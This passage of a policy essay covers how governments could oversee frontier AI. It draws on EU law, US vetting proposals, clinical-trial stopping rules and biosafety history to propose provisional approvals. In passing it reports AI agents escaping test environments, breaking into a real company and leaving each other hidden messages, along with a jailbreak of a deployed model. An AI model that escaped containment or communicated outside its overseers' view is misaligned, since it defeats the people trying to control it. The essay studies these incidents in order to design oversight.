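If the Commission has a "serious and substantiated concern" after such tests, it can require the company to reduce the risk. This standard suits unmeasured risks quite well, because the Commission has to give good reasons but doesn't have to estimate a probability. The Commission can also restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

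The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion a year, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The Commission must explain its decisions, and the company can challenge them in the EU's courts.

The main gap is that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Lawyers disagree about whether this exclusion prevents the Commission from acting on an accident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI has a straightforward argument that the Act doesn't apply, because it never meant to sell the research model.

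The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks into a real company has reached the real world, but OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside a simulation, which weakens this argument for applying the Act.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's duty to manage serious risks might therefore also cover a research version that shares its pretraining with a model already on sale in Europe. This would depend on how the company built the research version, which outsiders usually don't know.

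It would be strange if the AI Act covered a chatbot that gives bad advice but not an escaped agent that attacks a European hospital. The EU could amend the Act's research exclusion to stop applying once a model has affected someone else's computers. Ordinary laboratory research would stay exempt.

### Mandatory vetting

Several of the order's critics want to keep its process and make it mandatory. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) says the order has the basic structure of a workable system and that its main failure is that it is voluntary. The think tank Third Way also favours mandatory vetting. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, told CGTN (2026) that the government must be able to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

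Under such a law, a government agency would decide whether to allow a release, using its own tests and any evidence the law required developers to provide. Developers could not opt out of the review. If Congress doesn't define "unacceptable", officials would have about as much discretion as they had in June, with a much stronger power to refuse. The law could reduce this problem by stating who has the burden of proof, as drug law does.

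Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, even though it lost two models itself. It wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An approval system might also suit a large company because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for it, but that doesn't make the four conditions wrong.

Conner's proposal is narrower. The president could temporarily restrict a model but would have to disclose the decision, and the company could challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the president. The government would have to act to stop a model from going on sale. This approach would be quick in an emergency but would do little about a danger nobody had looked for.

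The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill in Congress that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a draft bill that would set out security testing for frontier models. Conner describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems that the June shutdown exposed. The most important details in any of these bills are whether the company can see the evidence and whether the agency must act by a deadline, since without one it could block a model by never finishing its review.

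### An industry standards body

Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The idea may have some official support. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The companies that signed the accord have already agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

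FINRA, which its members fund, writes rules for brokers, inspects their firms and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. Most firms that deal with the public have to join, so a broker can't escape the rules by leaving FINRA.

A similar AI body would have its own technical staff decide whether a model met its standards, using tests and inspections that every member had to accept. It could pay engineers far more than the government does and replace an outdated test in weeks. That speed would be a considerable advantage, given how quickly AISI's hardest network was beaten.

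The members would also pay the people who judge them. A few large companies could set standards that suit their own models and shut out smaller competitors. Even experienced inspectors can miss serious problems. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud.

An AI body modeled on FINRA would need a government supervisor like the SEC that could reject weak standards and hear appeals, so Congress would still have to legislate. Without a law, the body couldn't make companies join, and a company that disliked a decision could leave. Agreements between rivals to hold back products might also break antitrust law.

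| Proposal | Who would decide? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory vetting | A government agency | Its own tests, and records that developers must provide |
| Conner's temporary restriction | The president, subject to the courts and perhaps Congress | Whatever the government can defend in court |
| Industry standards body | The body's technical staff, under a government supervisor | Tests and inspections that all members accept |

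### Why approval needs a statute

An American agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The Supreme Court applied this principle to the president in 1952, when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it added that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Whether the public can use the most powerful AI models is very likely such a question.

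Export law avoids part of this problem. According to Just Security, the June order most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often uses such letters for chip exports to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may be why the order covered Anthropic's staff. But the law gives the government much less control over Americans. They lost access to Fable because Anthropic shut it down for everyone. A company that could reliably check its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans, including any criminals who knew the jailbreak.

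The 2018 law exempts these decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review. A company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution, but it can't bring the ordinary claim that an agency acted without good reason. These exemptions make export controls convenient for the government but a poor basis for a permanent oversight body.

### Free speech and model weights

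Even an approval system based on a clear statute could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are particularly hostile to prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

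In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech. A developer could compare them to computer code, which several courts have treated as speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption code. An appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the law was settled.

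The government could reply that weights are more like a machine. People can read code and learn from it, but nobody reads a model's weights to find out what its developer thinks. A court might also distinguish between publishing weights and selling access to a model through a website, which looks more like an ordinary service. Rules on training runs or the security of test environments have even less to do with speech, so they are probably safer from a free-speech challenge.

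The government's legal position is weakest on open-weight models, where a mistake is hardest to correct. It can shut down a hosted model after release, as it did with Fable, but it cannot recall published weights, so any review has to come before release. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

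Vagle recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts require them. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Under the ruling, the board had to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and prove its case there.

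Those rules conflict with drug-style approval, which requires the developer to show that a product is safe. If courts treated weights as speech, the government would have to show that publishing them was dangerous. When a risk cannot yet be measured, proving danger could be as hard as proving safety. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to submit weights for testing before publication and giving the agency perhaps 30 days to finish its tests and take any objection to a judge. The need for secrecy need not prevent this, because judges on the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance already review classified evidence in private.

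## Changing a decision as evidence comes in

A reviewer who must decide within 30 days can use only the evidence that exists by day 30. An oversight body can also use later evidence if it approves a step provisionally. For example, it might let a company offer a model to 500 customers for three months, then widen or withdraw the approval depending on what happens. Collingridge favoured such decisions because people can correct them. The body still has to work out how much new evidence should change its mind, a problem that medical researchers have studied for decades.

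### Boards that watch clinical trials

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who see the results of a clinical trial while it is still running. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee regularly reviews the data and recommends whether the sponsor should continue, modify or stop the trial. In many trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the new treatment, so the committee may be the only group that can see that one treatment is killing more people than the other.

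Many of these committees can only advise. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* describes a trial that treats pregnant women for a yeast infection to prevent early births. The trial's committee tells a steering group if the treatment is clearly working or clearly harmful, and the steering group makes the final decision. It could ignore a warning, but it would then have to explain any harm that followed.

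American drug regulations require a committee only for research on emergency patients who can't give consent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, requires one for every large late-stage or multi-site trial it supports. In November 2026, NIH proposed dropping its requirement, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes. Every clinical study NIH supports would instead need a monitoring plan suited to its risk. That would extend some monitoring to many more studies, but fewer large trials might have outsiders watching the results.

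### Why early stopping needs stronger evidence

A committee that checks the results repeatedly is more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one. If two treatments work equally well and researchers compare them once, by the usual standard, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that one is better. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* finds that if they stop whenever the difference seems convincing, this chance rises above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. With five looks, it is about 14%.

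In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a way to prevent this. Their method uses the z-score:

z = difference between the groups / standard error of the difference

The larger the z-score, the harder it is to explain the difference by chance. If the committee plans *K* equally spaced looks, it stops the trial at look *k* only if z, ignoring its sign, reaches:

*zₖ* = *C* × √(*K*/*k*)

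The constant *C*, about 2.04 for five looks, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The table applies the rule to a trial of 1,000 patients, half on each treatment, in which a fifth of all patients die.

| Look | Patients in each group | z needed to stop | Chance of such a gap at this look if the treatments are equal | Deaths that would stop the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 | 33 against 7 |
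| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 1 in 800 | 53 against 27 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 1 in 120 | 73 against 47 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 1 in 44 | 93 against 67 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 1 in 24 | 113 against 87 |

In this example, the trial stops at any look if the gap reaches 26 deaths. A gap that large is extraordinary after 40 deaths but much less surprising after 200.

Early decisions also call for care because a trial that stops when its results happen to look unusually good will exaggerate how well the treatment works, and slow side effects may not have appeared yet. Adding an early look does not have to make a study much larger. In the A/B testing example, one early look increased the study's maximum size by only 0.4% to 3.8%, depending on the reasons for which it could stop.

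SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* describes another method, by the statistician Stuart Pocock, that uses the same boundary at every look. For five looks, the boundary is about 2.41. A z-score of 3 at the first look would stop the trial under Pocock's rule but not under O'Brien and Fleming's, while a z-score of 2.2 at the last look would count as a real difference only under O'Brien and Fleming's. Researchers who chose the method after seeing the data could often get the answer they wanted. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, therefore recommends that researchers describe their early looks and stopping rules.

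Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. If 30 patients had died on a new drug and 10 on the old one, few committees would wait for the gap to grow from 20 deaths to 26 before acting.

### What AI projects lack

An oversight body can't calculate a boundary like this for an AI project, partly because it usually has no comparison group. If online fraud rises by 10% in the year after a release, nobody knows how much it would have risen without the release. A company could give a new feature to a random half of its customers and compare the two halves, which might show whether the feature harms the people who use it. This wouldn't work well for measuring harm to third parties, because a criminal who has the feature can defraud somebody who doesn't.

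AI projects also lack an agreed outcome to measure. Doctors can count deaths with little dispute. A committee watching a training run could count escapes, but these are harder to define. For part of May 2026, OpenAI's agents left each other messages in a software store, and staff could reasonably have disagreed about whether that was an escape.

Runs of one model also aren't independent in the way that patients in a trial are. They share the same training, so a thousand runs may all have the same flaw. When the company trains a new model, much of the evidence about the old one no longer applies.

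The body can still copy the clinical trial practice of deciding in advance when it will review results and which results would change its decision. It should also see the raw results as soon as the company does. The sponsor of a well-run trial doesn't see the interim comparison between treatment groups, but an AI company sees all the results first and can choose when to report them.

Repeated looks can mislead an AI body too. Suppose a company asks every month to relax a restriction, and the body has a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing each time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in a year is:

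1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The real figure would probably be lower, because the same people would be answering the same question. But a persistent company would still gain something by asking again, so the body should refuse to reopen a question unless the company brings new evidence. It should demand especially strong evidence to loosen a rule early, but it can accept weaker evidence to tighten one when a short pause would do little harm compared with the accident it might prevent.

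### How the rules on recombinant DNA loosened

The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with a local part of a much larger argument about recombinant DNA. In July 1973, scientists at a research conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy appointed a panel led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the panel recommended that scientists postpone certain experiments, that NIH set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and that experts hold an international conference.

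The panel published its appeal in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to hold off on adding genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria that didn't already have them, and on putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No law backed this moratorium, but scientists seem to have respected it.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment, which would be stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Laboratories could use physical barriers, such as sealed rooms, and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments.

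The danger levels were guesses, since nobody had fallen ill. But containment levels made a wrong guess fairly easy to correct, because officials could move an experiment up or down a level without banning it or lifting all restrictions. Anthropic later borrowed the idea of graded containment for its AI Safety Levels.

NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, and the committee turned the Asilomar agreement into detailed rules. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, took the rules to a public meeting in February 1976 and issued them that June. They set four levels of physical containment and generally required stricter containment for work with primate DNA than for work with plant DNA, because primate DNA seemed more likely to carry something that could infect people.

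Evidence then began to replace the guesses. Most experiments used a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that usually disappeared within days when volunteers swallowed it. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn this strain into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH also paid for a direct test, in which researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, although tiny amounts of the virus itself did.

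NIH loosened its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA research in December 1978, and in January 1980 it moved most experiments with the laboratory strain to the lowest containment level. The 1978 revision followed a long struggle, partly because the original rules had no good procedure for changing them, and a proposal to relax them could look like a proposal to break them. After 1978, NIH revised the rules about every three months for several years. The caution probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years.

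The RAC later reviewed gene therapy trials, and again loosened its rules with experience. In 1994, NIH created a faster route for types of trial that the committee had routinely reviewed and found to pose no significant risk, according to the Federal Register (1996). In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania. When NIH asked about similar trials, it learned of 691 serious medical problems among patients, and researchers had properly reported only 39 of them.

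Many of those patients were already very ill, so the therapy may not have caused most of the problems. But NIH had been judging gene therapy with much of the evidence missing. Before an oversight body loosens its rules because nothing has gone wrong, it needs to check that people are reporting problems.

NIH is now replacing the 1976 system. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biohazards, whether or not they involve altered DNA, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

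### What Asilomar left out

The main objection to Asilomar is that scientists who wanted to do the research decided how dangerous it was. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and the public had no vote. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

Defenders reply that the meeting could not have reached agreement in four days if it had tried to settle every question. Accidents were the urgent problem because laboratories were ready to start, while nobody could yet alter a person's genes. Journalists attended, and the public could take up the other questions later, as the people of Cambridge did with laboratory safety.

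This is a good defence of the order in which the scientists took the questions, but it is less convincing about what came afterwards, because nobody assigned the questions they left out to another body. Commercial ownership, for instance, was already an issue, since Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force.

Asilomar's reputation also benefits from the danger having turned out to be small. If the scientists had underestimated it and people had died, few would now admire how efficiently they reached agreement. AI companies negotiating shared capability thresholds would be in a similar position, since they too would be judging the danger of work they want to continue.

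### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some biologists make viruses and bacteria more contagious or more deadly so they can learn how an epidemic might start and how to prevent it. Critics fear that an altered germ could escape and start one. The US government has changed its rules on this "gain-of-function" research several times since 2014.

| Date | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
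| October 2014 | The White House | Paused new funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | NIH and the health department | Ended the pause and added an extra review before funding |
| May 2024 | The White House science office | Announced wider rules, to take effect on May 6, 2025 |
| May 5, 2025 | President Trump | Ordered a suspension of dangerous work and a new policy within 120 days |
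| July 2026 | The White House | Banned federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous work and planned a single review board for borderline cases |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at federal laboratories, which had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The government then commissioned a risk-benefit study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The study, more than 1,000 pages long, showed which experiments were riskier than others, but records of laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate reliably how likely any experiment was to start a pandemic.

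Scientists who estimated the risk of such work causing a pandemic disagreed widely. In 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year of work in one laboratory. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had made bird flu spread between ferrets, calculated that his own work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is more than three million times as high as his.

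The extra review step introduced in 2017, reported in *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017), did little to resolve this. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to send it to the reviewers, and by 2021 they had examined only three projects, far too few to show whether the process worked. The 2024 rules would have covered more projects, but Trump signed his order the day before they took effect. NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025 withdrew the agency's plans for applying them.

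In June 2025, NIH told researchers that it would suspend most of the dangerous work it was funding, at least until the new policy took effect, and end some foreign projects, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The government suspended 40 projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half concerned tuberculosis, a strange choice for a policy aimed at preventing pandemics, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

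The new policy came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. One passage gives them 180 days to issue the guidance, and another gives them 120. In mid-November, as the 120-day deadline arrived, Harvard Medical School still listed the NIH projects as paused.

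The policy fixes one weakness of the 2017 system. Researchers must state in writing whether their project might qualify as dangerous, and the new review board can audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers said no. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days where feasible and publish a yearly report. But the definitions are vague. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying that stopping some of this research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

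### Why evidence settled less about pathogens

People feared that recombinant DNA research might accidentally make ordinary bacteria dangerous, and scientists could test this safely in mice. In gain-of-function research, the scientist may be trying to make the germ more dangerous. The dispute there is about how often germs escape from laboratories and whether the knowledge is worth having, and no single experiment can answer either question.

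A clean safety record is weaker evidence when the feared harm is rare. If recombinant bacteria had been as dangerous as some people feared, laboratory workers would probably have fallen ill fairly soon. But a pandemic could be very unlikely in any one year and still be an unacceptable risk. By the rule of three, ruling out a 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic per laboratory with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of laboratory work without one, equivalent to 30 laboratories working for a century.

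By the late 1970s, most biologists agreed that the rules on recombinant DNA were too strict. Experts on dangerous pathogens are still divided over the rules for pathogen research, and the argument over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory has divided them further. If the evidence can't settle a question, the rules are likely to change when the government does.

AI poses both kinds of problem. Agents escape from test environments often enough for an oversight body to learn whether containment is improving, much as NIH learned about its bacteria. A permanent loss of control is closer to the pathogen case. A body could reasonably loosen its rules on test environments after a year with few escapes, but it shouldn't treat that year as proof that catastrophe is unlikely.

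### The terms of a provisional approval

Suppose a company asks to train agents that work together for long periods. The oversight body can't estimate the danger, but it can approve the training run on terms like the following examples.

| Term | What the approval says |
|---|---|
| Scope | One training run in a closed environment, with no live internet access |
| Expiry | After 60 days, or earlier if a new version passes an agreed capability test |
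| Automatic stop | An agent reaches an outside computer, or monitoring fails for an hour |
| Report | The company tells the body within 24 hours, even if it doesn't know the cause |
| Restart | The company has found and fixed the cause, and an outside team has tried and failed to repeat the escape |
| Loosening | Not before day 30, and only on new evidence |
| Responsible person | A named official must reopen the case within two days of a report |

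The expiry date requires the company to make the case for continuing. Without one, the body would have to notice a problem and find the time to act on it. The US pathogen policy requires a review of its own rules at least every four years, and NIH (2026) proposes that each institution's written promise to follow its biosafety rules also last four years. Four years would be far too long for AI. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows more than 1,000-fold in that time.

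An oversight body that renews dozens of short-term approvals every two months may stop reading them. It could ask the company to list only what has changed since the last approval, and focus on those changes.

The pathogen policy requires a researcher who finds that an experiment may have become dangerous to halt it at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. NIH's older rules allow 30 days for most incidents, though they require immediate notice of some exposures to dangerous germs. A 24-hour limit seems closer to right for an AI agent that can break into another company in a weekend.

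The pathogen policy's penalties are harder to defend. A researcher who fails to recognise that an experiment has become dangerous can lose federal funding for up to five years, the same maximum as for lying about the danger. An AI oversight body should punish concealment much more severely than an honest mistake, or staff may decide that it is safer not to look for problems.

A project team should be able to meet the conditions for restarting its work. The tuberculosis researchers whose work stopped in 2025 have to wait for officials to finish writing guidance, and no experiment they could do would speed that up. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting its largest training run and judged whether it had met them. It would be better for the oversight body to write the conditions when it orders the stop and for people outside the project to check whether they have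 been met.

### Pressure to tighten or loosen

An oversight body faces the most pressure to loosen its rules just before a big release or when a rival developer has released something better, and the most pressure to tighten them just after an accident. These are bad times to reconsider the rules in general, although an accident may well be good evidence about a particular project.

One option is to make tightening restrictions quick but temporary. A single official could stop a project immediately, but the stop would lapse after 30 days unless the full body confirmed it and gave reasons. Only the full body could loosen restrictions, and its decision would have to name the new evidence. Without new evidence, the company would have to wait for the next scheduled review.

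A stop that expires unless renewed could lapse because the members were away. After a serious incident, it would be safer for the stop to continue until the body decided otherwise, with a duty to publish a reason every month. The stop could still turn into an indefinite ban, but people would be able to see that happening and complain.

Somebody also has to be responsible for starting the new review. When a team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board in May 2026, the company apparently had nobody whose job was to ask whether the tests should still go ahead. The pathogen policy requires each institution to name a contact who certifies its applications and receives reports of problems. An AI body should have a similar official, with a deputy who can also reopen a case if the official does not.

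### Where provisional approval is harder for AI

The recombinant DNA rules worked partly because biology moved slowly enough for officials to keep up. NIH first made a major revision to its 1976 guidelines more than two years later, and the same strain of bacteria was still in use. An AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. Evidence about the old model will help reviewers assess the new one, but less than evidence about *E. coli* from 1976 helped NIH in 1978.

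Oversight in biology also depended on public money, because NIH could make laboratories follow its guidelines only when it was paying for their research. Many private companies submitted their work voluntarily, but Congress never passed a law requiring them to. Even the 2026 pathogen policy does not ban privately funded work, though the government is considering further rules for it. Frontier AI companies mostly pay for their own research, so an oversight body needs a law or a binding agreement before it can withdraw an approval that a company wants to keep.

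The most serious difference is that a laboratory that loses its approval can destroy its bacteria, while an AI company has to know where all the copies of a model are before it can delete them. After OpenAI shut down its main research model in July 2026, finding another version from the same family took four days. A provisional approval should therefore require a complete list of copies and related versions, and the oversight body should test whether the company can switch them all off.

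None of these measures work for published weights, because an expiry date has no effect on copies people have already downloaded. The body could approve a hosted version first and learn from it, but it should require stronger evidence before approving publication of the weights, since that decision can't be reversed.
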